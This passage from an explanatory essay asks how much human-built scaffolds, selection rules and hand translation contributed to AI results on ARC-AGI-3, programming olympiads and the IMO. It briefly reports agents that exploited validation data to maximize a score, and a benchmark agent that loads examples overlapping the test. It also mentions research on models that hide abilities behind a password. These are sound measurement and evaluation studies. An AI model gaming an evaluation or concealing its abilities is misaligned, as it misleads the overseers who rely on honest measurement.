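| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

At extra-high effort, replacing GPT-5.5 with the newer GPT-5.6-sol raised the general agent's score by about 20 points. Keeping GPT-5.5 and switching to the specialized scaffold raised it by about 21, so the model and the scaffold made a similar difference. At maximum effort, the specialized scaffold added only 8 points to the newer model's score, although a score of 89.6 doesn't leave room for much more.

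A result from one pairing of model and scaffold may not hold for another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how the same model adopted different methods in different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, read results from images at a rate of 3% in one scaffold and 62% in another. The paper concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable."

### When did people write the scaffold, and what did they put in it?

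The *timing* test checks whether the authors wrote the scaffold before or after they saw the tasks, and it needs no new runs. STeP fails this test because its policies were written for known tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) relays a more worrying report that one of the official agents in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, loads worked examples that overlap with the test itself.

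Rodionov developed his reporting instruction while experimenting on ARC-AGI-3, so one would expect it to succeed there. It also raised the average maze score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. This is better evidence that the instruction is useful in general, because he did not use maze results to choose it.

The algebra plan in the pencil pipeline would pass the timing test because it is far older than any AI benchmark. He-Yueya and colleagues' hint that a solution uses every number might fail it. Like a held-out task, the timing test can rule out fitting to particular questions, but not a built-in method.

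The remaining test is to estimate how much task-specific information the scaffold contains. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) proposed a practical version of description length for machine-learning results. They imagine a referee who knows everything humanity knew before the test set was created, but nothing about the test set itself. The description length of a result is the length of the shortest instructions that would let this referee reproduce it. The instructions need to include only what the referee couldn't have known, so general knowledge of the field doesn't add to their length.

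Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, turned this into an experiment. One AI agent tried many ways to train a model, using scores on a validation set (data for comparing attempts) as feedback. Another agent compressed the best strategy into a very short prompt. A fresh agent, given only that prompt and the training data, tried to match the result. For one small language model, a 16-token prompt was enough.

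Short prompts are reassuring because there aren't many of them. If a prompt has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, and the validation set has n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the gap between the fresh agent's validation accuracy and its true accuracy is at most

√[((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2n].

With 16 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guarantee comes to about 4.5 percentage points. It is weaker for longer prompts, which could contain more of the validation set's peculiarities. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. The advantages these agents gained from the data disappeared when a fresh agent had to work from a short prompt.

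The instructions for the pencil pipeline would fit in a paragraph, which is much too short to hold the answers to thousands of problems, so the pipeline is nothing like Block's lookup machine. But the three words "write an equation" contain the main idea. The information test is good at detecting stored answers but poor at detecting a supplied insight, because a short hint can save a very long search. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven improvements to computer systems, a search stalled with a generic prompt, so the researchers added targeted hints about algorithms to get it moving again. Chollet's formula has the same weakness, because it counts the bits in a piece of knowledge and ignores how hard those bits were to find.

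### When two tests disagree

Rodionov's specialized scaffold passes the information test reasonably well, since it contains no game rules or solutions that the general agent lacks. It sorts observations by level and attempt, makes the agent keep a written description of the game, and uses a script to restart lost games. The general agent was allowed to organize its files and notes in the same way, and its instructions explained when to restart.

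The removal test, by contrast, suggests that the scaffold contributes to the solution. Without the specialized scaffold, the best model's score fell from 97.9 to 91.0 even when it had the reporting instruction, and the weakest setting fell from 53.2 to 34.9. In a simpler example, adding scripted restarts recovered between 34% and 60% of the difference, even though the restarts follow a rule that the agent had already read.

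Rodionov suggests that the specialized scaffold may help the agent use information it already has, or may simply cause it to do more computation. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialized agent used nearly seven times as many tokens as the general one, weighted by their approximate cost. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the designers deserve credit for organizing the work but not for solving the puzzles. The removal test shows how much the scaffold mattered, but not whether it contained the solution.

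### What does success or failure show?

Success with a custom-built pipeline is evidence that the whole system can do that task. Chollet considers this a perfectly good measure when people only want the task done, such as the school that wants its word problems answered. Kapoor and colleagues add that a company choosing a product also needs to know what the system costs and whether it will keep working when its surroundings change. A researcher evaluating the model can conclude only that it did its part of the task, which may have been easy.

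Success with a general-purpose scaffold is better evidence about the model, because the model had to work out the steps itself, but the result may still depend on the scaffold used. In a small test on τ-bench's retail tasks, described in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, switching between four ready-made scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 27 percentage points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends trying several scaffolds when judging the model, and counting the scaffold as part of the system when judging what a developer will deploy.

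Failure is harder to interpret. Someone who saw only the general agent's 27.6 on ARC-AGI-3 might have concluded that GPT-5.5 was bad at these games, but the same model at the same effort scored 53.2 in the specialized scaffold. Researchers call drawing out what a model can do *elicitation*. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that hides abilities in models behind a password, notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release. In its guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities, which it describes as reasoned guesses, METR (2024) recommends giving the model the best available scaffold and tools, and distinguishing failures that more work might fix from those it probably wouldn't. Britain's AI Security Institute notes that different attackers would get different results from the same model because they vary in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing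 power.

At some point, though, help starts supplying an ability instead of drawing it out. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Whether that reveals a hidden ability depends on the feedback. "Check your work" relies on what the model can already do, whereas "the error is in the third loop" does part of the job for it. A model that fails with a poor scaffold may still have the ability. If it keeps failing after several capable teams have tried good general scaffolds, the ability is much more likely to be missing.

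### Isn't there human design in everything?

The tests allow human design in a scaffold, as long as it contains nothing about how to solve the task. Advice to report difficulties is acceptable, for example, because it would suit an agent filling in a tax return as well as one playing a game. Still, no scaffold is neutral, and even Rodionov's general agent works from prompts that a person wrote. Changing one instruction moved its ARC-AGI-3 score by between 1 and 7 points. Chollet accepts that every task involves some priors, and asks test makers to list the ones they assume.

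A stronger objection is that training data contains human knowledge too. A model's skill at algebra depends partly on the people who wrote the countless solutions it was trained on, so it seems arbitrary to discount a prompt and not a textbook. Chollet would discount both. On his measure, a high score with a general-purpose scaffold doesn't prove intelligence either, because it may come from training on more data. But the distinction still matters for predicting how a model will do on its next task, because the model will keep what it learned in training but won't have the prompts that the pencil team wrote for its pipeline.

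A pupil who learned algebra from a teacher still gets credit for solving problems with it. Chollet's framework allows for teaching, since better practice lets the same learner show more ability. But a pupil who has learned to set up equations can do it next week without the worksheet, and may notice that a puzzle about people's ages has the same form as the problems they practiced. The pencil pipeline gives the model a worksheet every time and never requires it to decide when algebra applies.

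Giving a model some lessons and then a new problem is closer to teaching. In one of Rodionov's experiments, agents worked through seven tutorial mazes with the map visible before trying a maze whose map was hidden. The tutorials lowered the general agent's average score from 50.9 to 46.7 with GPT-5.5 at high effort, but raised it from 60.4 to 62.6 with GPT-5.6-sol at extra-high effort.

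## Did hand-written selection strategies win programming contests for AI?

In a programming contest, entrants write a program for each problem and submit it to a judge, software that runs the program on hidden tests. They can try again if it fails, but often only a limited number of times. A language model can write thousands of programs for one problem, so a team that enters a model needs a selection rule to decide which few to submit. Several well-known results came from systems with elaborate selection rules. The rules added a lot of points, and in one case they raised a score from far below gold-medal level to a gold medal. But they could only pick out good programs the model had already written.

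### A million programs, ten submissions

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described the first system that could compete with human entrants. Researchers at DeepMind trained a model on public code and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs with the model, half in Python and half in C++. It put a random difficulty rating and random topic tags in each prompt, which made the programs more varied.

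AlphaCode then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and threw out those that failed, usually about 99%. Thousands could remain, many of them the same solution written in different ways. A second model wrote new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped programs that gave the same outputs into clusters. It submitted up to ten programs, one from each cluster, starting with the largest cluster. Li and colleagues suggested that this order worked because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

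In simulated entries to ten contests on the programming contest website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of entrants. Without the filter, generating more programs hardly helped, because ten random picks from a huge pool were nearly always wrong. Clustering mattered less. With 100,000 programs per problem, it raised the share of test problems solved from 27.7% with the filter alone to 29.6%.

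The filter contains no knowledge of algorithms and uses only tests that every human entrant can see. Google DeepMind (2022) described the selection stage as a replacement for competitors' trial and error, in which they compile, test and debug a program before submitting it. AlphaCode's model could not run its own code, so the designers built that step into the scaffold.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar pipeline built around a much stronger model, Gemini Pro. AlphaCode 2 kept the ten largest clusters of programs and used another model to score the programs and select the best one from each cluster. It solved 43% of 77 recent problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and did better than an estimated 85% of entrants. When human programmers added filtering rules, it passed the 90th percentile.

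AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million. Its filter removed about 95% of programs on average, which would leave roughly five out of a hundred, fewer than the ten it could submit. Clustering and scoring would then have had very little effect on which programs were submitted, so most of the improvement probably came from the model and its training.

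### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

OpenAI used a more elaborate version of this approach at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The IOI had six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks, such as a version with smaller inputs. Entrants can make 50 submissions per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI's system o1-ioi. It used a version of o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and trained this version further on hard programming problems.

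1. The team divided each problem into its subtasks, using the official scoring guide. They made a separate copy of the problem for each subtask and removed the information about the others.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and validators to check whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, until it had 256 inputs.
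4. The system ran all the candidate programs on these inputs and put two programs in the same cluster only if their outputs always matched.
5. It scored each program with a learned scoring function and with penalties for failing the public tests or making errors on the generated ones. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. The team tuned the weights by trying random values in simulated contests on earlier years' IOI problems.
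6. It took turns between the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster each time. It stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks. If a harder subtask included one it had already solved, it rejected any program that disagreed with the known solution on the easier inputs.

The designers mostly supplied knowledge of the contest, such as how the scoring works and which penalties would have improved results in previous years, and hardly any knowledge of algorithms. The 2024 problems were new to them, so they couldn't have built in the answers, but they had fitted the strategy closely to this one competition.

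### How much was the strategy worth?

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 at the live contest, which put it in the 49th percentile. El-Kishky and colleagues calculated that 50 random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. When they allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14 without any selection strategy, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

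The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the strategy couldn't find most of them. It gained a little over a quarter of the 206 points that separated random choice from submitting nearly everything. The score of 362.14 overstates the model's ability, though, because the official judge did the selection, and telling which of 10,000 programs works is part of solving the problem. All three scores came from programs written for separate subtasks, so they don't show how much the team's division of the problems helped.

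The Codeforces results make it a little easier to separate the effects of the strategy's parts. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, and an entrant rated 122 points above another should finish higher about two times in three.

| System | Codeforces rating | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1807 | 134 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 285 |
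| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 122 |
| o3 | 2724 | 510 |

Selection raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, including 285 from a filter that almost any entrant would think of. Clustering, scoring and tuned penalties added the other 122. These shares depend partly on the order in which the researchers added the parts, since clustering might have added more if the filter hadn't come first. Replacing o1-ioi with o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, raised the rating by more than the entire selection strategy had.

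### What o3 did for itself

The researchers also gave o3 the 2024 IOI problems after the contest. They gave it each problem whole, generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted 50 of them. o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold.

During training, o3 had developed a way to check its own work. When it was hard to tell whether a program was correct, o3 often wrote a second program that tried every possibility. A brute-force program is too slow for the contest's large inputs but much easier to get right. o3 then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results. In one example, it generated random strings of the letters *a* and *b*, up to four characters long, and looked for any case where the two programs gave different answers.

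o1-ioi's scaffold had also compared programs on generated inputs, but it compared thousands of attempts at the full solution, which could all contain the same mistake. A brute-force program is usually a better check because it works in a different way. And the designers didn't have to tell o3 to write one. *LiveOIBench*, a comparison of 34 models on informatics olympiad problems, gives some wider support for the importance of checking. Its results suggest that stronger models do better because they put more effort into analysing the problem and verifying the solution, rather than exploring lots of random ideas.

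### Did o3 really make selection unnecessary?

El-Kishky and colleagues concluded that o3's techniques "eliminated the need for the hand-engineered clustering and selection pipelines" of o1-ioi. This is mostly right, but people still chose a selection rule for o3. On the IOI problems, they used a very simple one, submitting the 50 programs on which the model had used the most computation. The researchers didn't report how well 50 programs chosen at random would have done.

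The Codeforces rating of 2724 depended on selection too. The researchers drew 1,162 programs per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, which was also part of o1-ioi's strategy, before submitting up to ten. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have had about a 5% chance of including one of them, but the first program submitted was correct. Across all 102 problems in the paper's appendix, o3 solved 73 with the ranking and would have solved about 62 on average with ten random picks per problem. Both systems in the last row of the table therefore had help with selection.

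o3 also had much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and OpenAI used a later version of o3, trained on newer data, for the IOI problems than for Codeforces. Running o3 with o1-ioi's strategy, or o1-ioi with o3's simple rule, would have shown more clearly how much the model and the strategy each contributed.

Still, o1-ioi needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach a gold-medal score, while o3 needed only 50 submissions and far fewer generated programs. That difference is too large for a rule about computation time to explain. Training replaced most of the hand-built strategy, as Sutton's lesson would predict, though some selection remained.

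### A strategy that did win gold

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) showed that selection could still matter enormously for a weaker model. Its pipeline, GenCluster, used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. GenCluster generated 5,000 programs per subtask and followed o1-ioi's method through the clustering step, then held a tournament. In each cluster, the program with the longest reasoning was chosen to play ten matches against programs from other clusters. In each match, the model read both programs and judged which was better. GenCluster submitted programs from the clusters with the most wins.

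The researchers also tried other selection rules on the model's programs for the 2025 IOI, always with 50 submissions per problem.

| Selection rule | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs were most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament with random representatives | 406.49 |
| GenCluster's full tournament | 446.75 |

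The tournament raised the score from far below the gold threshold of 438.3 to about 8 points above it, though the researchers did only one run at this scale. This is the clearest case in which a selection strategy won the medal. Even so, the model wrote the tests and judged the matches, while people supplied the procedure. Asking a model to compare two answers and keep the better one would also work for essays.

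Starting with the largest clusters, as AlphaCode did, was no better than choosing at random. The IOI problems were so hard that the model rarely solved them, and a large cluster could easily consist of programs that made the same mistake.

Choosing the longest reasoning, which is close to the rule used for o3, did worse than random choice. Long reasoning may have been a better sign of success in o3 than in gpt-oss-120b. Or the rule may have hardly mattered for o3 because so many of its programs were good, which would support the OpenAI researchers' conclusion. It's hard to tell which without a random baseline for o3.

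GenCluster still needed a good enough model. Samadi and colleagues tested three other open-weight models with 5,000 programs per subtask, and none would have reached gold even with unlimited submissions. The pipeline also used a lot of compute, with about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and as many again for the tournament.

### The contests of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's own entry to the 2025 IOI scored 533.29, behind only five of the 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI used a group of general-purpose reasoning models and didn't train any of them specifically for the IOI. Its main model had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI didn't publish the selection procedure.

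A month later, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best student team solved eleven. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the system chose its own submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems on the first submission, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth.

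If this description is accurate, the designers' knowledge of programming contests played little part in the scaffold. But something still had to run several models and choose between their answers, and OpenAI hasn't explained how that worked, so a correct first submission could be the only program the system wrote or one chosen from thousands. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold level at the ICPC, with similarly few details from Google. In 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI system beat every human at a contest on AtCoder, another major programming site.

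The 2026 IOI result is much better documented. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that attempted the problems during the contest, unofficially but with the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. It scored 535.4. The human champion, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (People's Daily, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). The NVIDIA team believes this was the first time an AI system had beaten the top human score on an IOI problem set. At its peak, the system had access to 760 GPUs.

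Its scaffold, GenCorrect, runs for five rounds. In each round, the model writes about 200 programs, and the scaffold submits ten that differ from one another. The next prompt includes some of the submitted programs and their scores on each subtask, so the model can learn from what went wrong. To choose among similar programs, the scaffold uses a crude rule that gives higher scores to longer code and to code with a "main" function, even though the prompt tells the model not to write one.

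GenCorrect shows the model all the subtasks and lets it choose one to work on, rather than dividing the problem in advance. The designers still supply contest strategy through the prompt, which directs the model to pick a subtask without full marks, preferably the one with the most points still available. For the live contest, the team also expanded the last round to 1,000 programs and added a selection procedure based on GenCluster's.

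These additions probably didn't win the contest. In five later runs, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live score was within the standard version's normal range. The rounds of feedback matter much more. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the same model averaged 343.9 after one round and 502.0 after five. The scaffold passes the scores back to the model, but the model has to work out how to improve the program. Human contestants get the same feedback, and a model with a general-purpose scaffold could use it too if it could make submissions.

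Much of the contest-specific work had also moved into training. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 past problems and used a stronger model to write worked solutions. Training on this material, along with some reinforcement learning, raised a small model's single-attempt score at the 2025 IOI from 130 to 291. GenCorrect, which allowed the model 50 submissions per problem, then raised the score to 468.

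## How much of AI's olympiad mathematics came from hand-built solvers and human translation?

Language models often write proofs that look convincing but contain a mistake, and a proof can't be tested by running it on examples, as a program can in a programming contest. The first AI systems to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) avoided this problem by working in formal languages, in which software can check every step. People designed these languages, wrote much of the reasoning software and translated the problems by hand.

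The IMO is a six-problem contest for school students, with each problem worth seven points. In 2024, human translators and hand-built software contributed a lot to the best AI score, especially in geometry. From 2025, language models that read the problems in ordinary English did better without either, although some still received hints or used an elaborate procedure to check their work.

### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

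Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, described AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in plane geometry. It alternates between a *deduction engine*, conventional software with no machine learning that derives what follows from the known facts, and a small language model that proposes new points to add to the diagram.

The engine has geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y", such as the rule that a midpoint divides a segment into two equal lengths. It also has algebraic rules, which do what students call angle chasing. The engine writes each angle as the difference between the directions of two lines, so the statement that two angles are equal becomes an equation like a − b = c − d. (Equal ratios of lengths take the same form once the engine takes logarithms.) It then solves all the equations together. For example,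 from

a − b = b − c,  d − c = a − d  and  b − c = c − e

it deduces that b = d. If b and d are the directions of two lines, the lines are parallel.

Many olympiad proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. There are infinitely many to choose from, and the engine can't introduce any by itself. Trinh and colleagues illustrate the solution with the very easy theorem that if sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, so are the angles at B and C.

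1. The engine starts with AB = AC and applies its rules until it runs out of new statements. It doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now knows that BD = DC and that D lies on the line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, because they share AD, so the angles ABD and ACD are equal. These are the angles at B and C.

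On harder problems, AlphaGeometry can repeat this loop up to 16 times while exploring 512 alternatives in parallel. It added three points to solve Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO.

The model learned to suggest points without seeing any human proofs. The researchers ran the engine on nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and collected 100 million different theorems with their proofs. In about 9 million of them, the proof used a point that the theorem's statement didn't need, and the model learned from these examples which points were useful to add. The model still learned from people indirectly, because people chose the rules used by the engine that generated its training data.

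### How many problems needed the language model?

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from IMOs since 2000, and also tried the engine with other ways of adding points.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine, with algebraic rules | 14 |
| Full engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
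| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The hand-built engine solved almost half the problems by itself, and the language model added another 11. Hand-written rules about where to add points, used in place of the language model, added only 4, even though the researchers ran that version on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing power. The model had learned something that the hand-written rules lacked. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, solved none of the problems when it had to write whole proofs.

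On a larger set of 231 problems, which included textbook exercises, the gap was much smaller. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the version with hand-written rules solved 92.2%.

A few months later, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a method the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978 could solve many of the problems. The method turns geometry into algebra. Software gives each point coordinates, writes the given facts as polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from them.

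Adding the right point is a creative step in a traditional geometric proof, but algebra can sometimes make it unnecessary, as in the theorem about equal angles. With B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y), AB = AC means that x² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², so x = ½. The slopes that determine the angles at B and C, y/x and y/(1 − x), are therefore equal. This proof doesn't need the midpoint D or any other new point.

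Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with solving ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, even though their software couldn't express four of the problems. When they combined Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine, without a language model, they solved 21 problems on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem. By the researchers' estimate, an average silver medallist would solve 22.9 and an average gold medallist 25.9.

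AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of those 21 problems. The other 19 were among the 25 it solved, so it needed the language model for at most six problems that these two older methods couldn't solve. Hand-written rules for adding points have also improved since then, and *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents a solver based on them.

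This makes AlphaGeometry weaker evidence that language models can reason about geometry. The model's suggestions still made a real contribution, because AlphaGeometry's proofs look like a student's, while Wu's method produces long algebraic calculations that people can't easily read. But olympiad geometry was an unusually favourable subject for AI, since mathematicians had already worked out how to mechanize so much of it.

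### What did the geometry translators leave out?

AlphaGeometry can't read English, so the researchers translated the 30 test problems by hand into a specialized language. This language could express about 75% of the IMO's geometry problems, excluding combinatorial ones. The researchers chose a simple language that was sufficient for the test problems, so they designed part of the system with the test in mind.

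Translation can also change a problem. In Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO, students had to show that a point lies between B and C. AlphaGeometry proved that the point is on the line through B and C, and Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that its proof doesn't guarantee the rest. (They also found that AlphaGeometry hadn't used one of the problem's conditions, and so had proved a more general theorem than the translated one.)

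For AlphaGeometry 2, the developers extended the language to cover moving points and more kinds of equation. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the share of IMO geometry problems the language could express rose from 66% to 88%, and the share the system solved rose from 54% to 84%. The first version had solved about 82% of the problems it could express. At that rate, the larger language alone would have raised the share solved to about 72%, assuming the newly expressible problems were no harder than the others. On this rough estimate, more than half of the improvement came from people expanding the language.

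### AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad

For the other subjects, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which works in Lean, a general language for computer-checked mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions, and Lean rejects any invalid step. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which a version of Google's Gemini model had translated from roughly a million ordinary problems.

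The team froze AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO, so the problems were new to both the system and its developers. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. Four of these required finding an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, and proving it correct. The experts left the answer blank, and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 guesses for each problem. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

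AlphaProof searched for full proofs using test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the task it is trying to solve. For each problem, Gemini and ordinary code produced hundreds of thousands of variations, such as simpler cases or possible intermediate results. AlphaProof trained on these along with the original, which took two to three days per problem. It solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, the last of which only five human contestants had solved, but failed on the two combinatorics problems.

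AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Together, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six, so the comparison with medallists is generous to the AI systems.

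### Does translation into Lean give away the solution?

The experts' translations contained neither the answers nor the proofs. They also helped much less than the two columns of numbers that BACON's developers gave it, because someone translating a whole problem has to include all its conditions, useful or not. The IMO judges the team consulted mainly cared whether AlphaProof could solve the formal versions. Hubert and colleagues also point out that students receive the problems in their own languages.

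That comparison is imperfect, because a student who reads a problem in Spanish still has to work out what it means mathematically, which is sometimes difficult. Problem 5 was about a snail trying to cross a grid of squares with hidden monsters. Stating it in Lean requires an exact definition of a strategy for the snail. The experts' first attempts failed, and after a day they still didn't have a correct version. Human translators did this work for AlphaProof, which couldn't solve the problem anyway.

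Translation was probably not the hard part of the problems AlphaProof solved. In a side experiment, the team's automatic translator produced correct versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6, exactly the three that AlphaProof solved. A small change in wording can make a formal proof easier or harder, and the team didn't report whether AlphaProof could have proved those versions as quickly. Still, the experiment is good evidence that human translation didn't provide the solutions.

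People also helped in other ways, such as adding about 100 elementary theorems and some general tools to Lean's library. The developers designed these to be useful for many problems, and the library's maintainers later accepted many of them. AlphaProof deserves more credit for its three solutions than AlphaGeometry does for most of its 25, because no hand-built solver could have produced them. But the system was still specialized for formal proofs, and it needed another specialized system for geometry.

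### Gold medals in plain English

At the 2025 IMO, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, by solving the first five problems. Their models read the official problems and wrote proofs in English within the students' time limit. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that its model had no tools or internet access. OpenAI also said that it had used general-purpose techniques and hadn't built the model for the IMO.

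Google DeepMind's model had more help with mathematics. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that the team trained it on data about solving problems and proving theorems, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and put "general hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems" in its instructions. The model also explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. This general advice is similar to what a student gets from a coach, and the team couldn't have tailored it to problems nobody had seen. It's hard to say how much the hints helped, though, without a run that left them out.

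The IMO's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI didn't officially enter and had three former medallists grade its answers. Neither kind of grading could establish how the systems worked. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO's review didn't cover the system or the process behind it, and Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the organizers couldn't confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved.

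The results show that language models no longer needed a geometry engine or a Lean translator to reach gold. They are less informative about creativity. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five problems the models solved required only abilities that earlier models had already demonstrated, and that neither system solved the one really hard problem.

### Could a public model have won gold with the right pipeline?

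Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tried to get a similar result from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model. Their scaffold calls the same model in different roles.

1. The model writes a solution, following a prompt that emphasizes rigour and tells it to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. It reviews and improves the solution.
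3. A call with a different prompt checks the proof line by line and lists any errors or gaps.
4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model corrects the solution and sends it back to be checked.

The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes the check five times. It stops if serious errors keep appearing, and the researchers could restart it as often as they liked.

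Gemini solved the first five problems, but in the original experiments the researchers gave it hints for two of them. The hint for Problem 1 was to use mathematical induction, which means proving a statement for one number and then showing that each case leads to the next. The hint for Problem 2 was to use coordinates. Without those two solutions, Gemini would have scored 21 points in the original experiments, far below the gold-medal threshold.

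Huang and Yang argued that the hints only saved the model some searching. They later removed them from the prompts, left the code unchanged and got correct solutions to both problems using more computation. This largely answers the objection, since the model could evidently find both methods itself. Induction and coordinates are also among the first things an experienced contestant would try. A more specific hint would be harder to defend. One commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* wrote that even including the number 6 in a prompt for Problem 4 would be cheating.

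Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with the pipeline. In tests by MathArena, which evaluates models on new mathematics contests, it scored 31.6% when it wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best. With the pipeline it solved five of the six problems, as did Grok-4 and GPT-5, without hints. (Huang and Yang give the score as 85.7%, but five full solutions are worth 83.3%.) All three failed on Problem 6.

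Some of the improvement probably came from extra computation. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens for reasoning in one call, and it nearly always ran out on the first attempt, so the second step let it continue with a new allowance. Huang and Yang's comparison doesn't separate the effect of careful checking from that of more reasoning, though they consider it a measure of the pipeline's contribution.

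The researchers' prompts contain a lot of advice about what makes a proof rigorous and almost none about how to find one. They contributed persistence and good checking habits, and the model came up with the mathematical ideas. Advice about rigor should help with other contests too, and MathArena confirmed this with a competition for university students held after the code became public. The pipeline raised Gemini's score there from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved it from 92nd to 3rd among 434 human participants.

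### The 2026 olympiad

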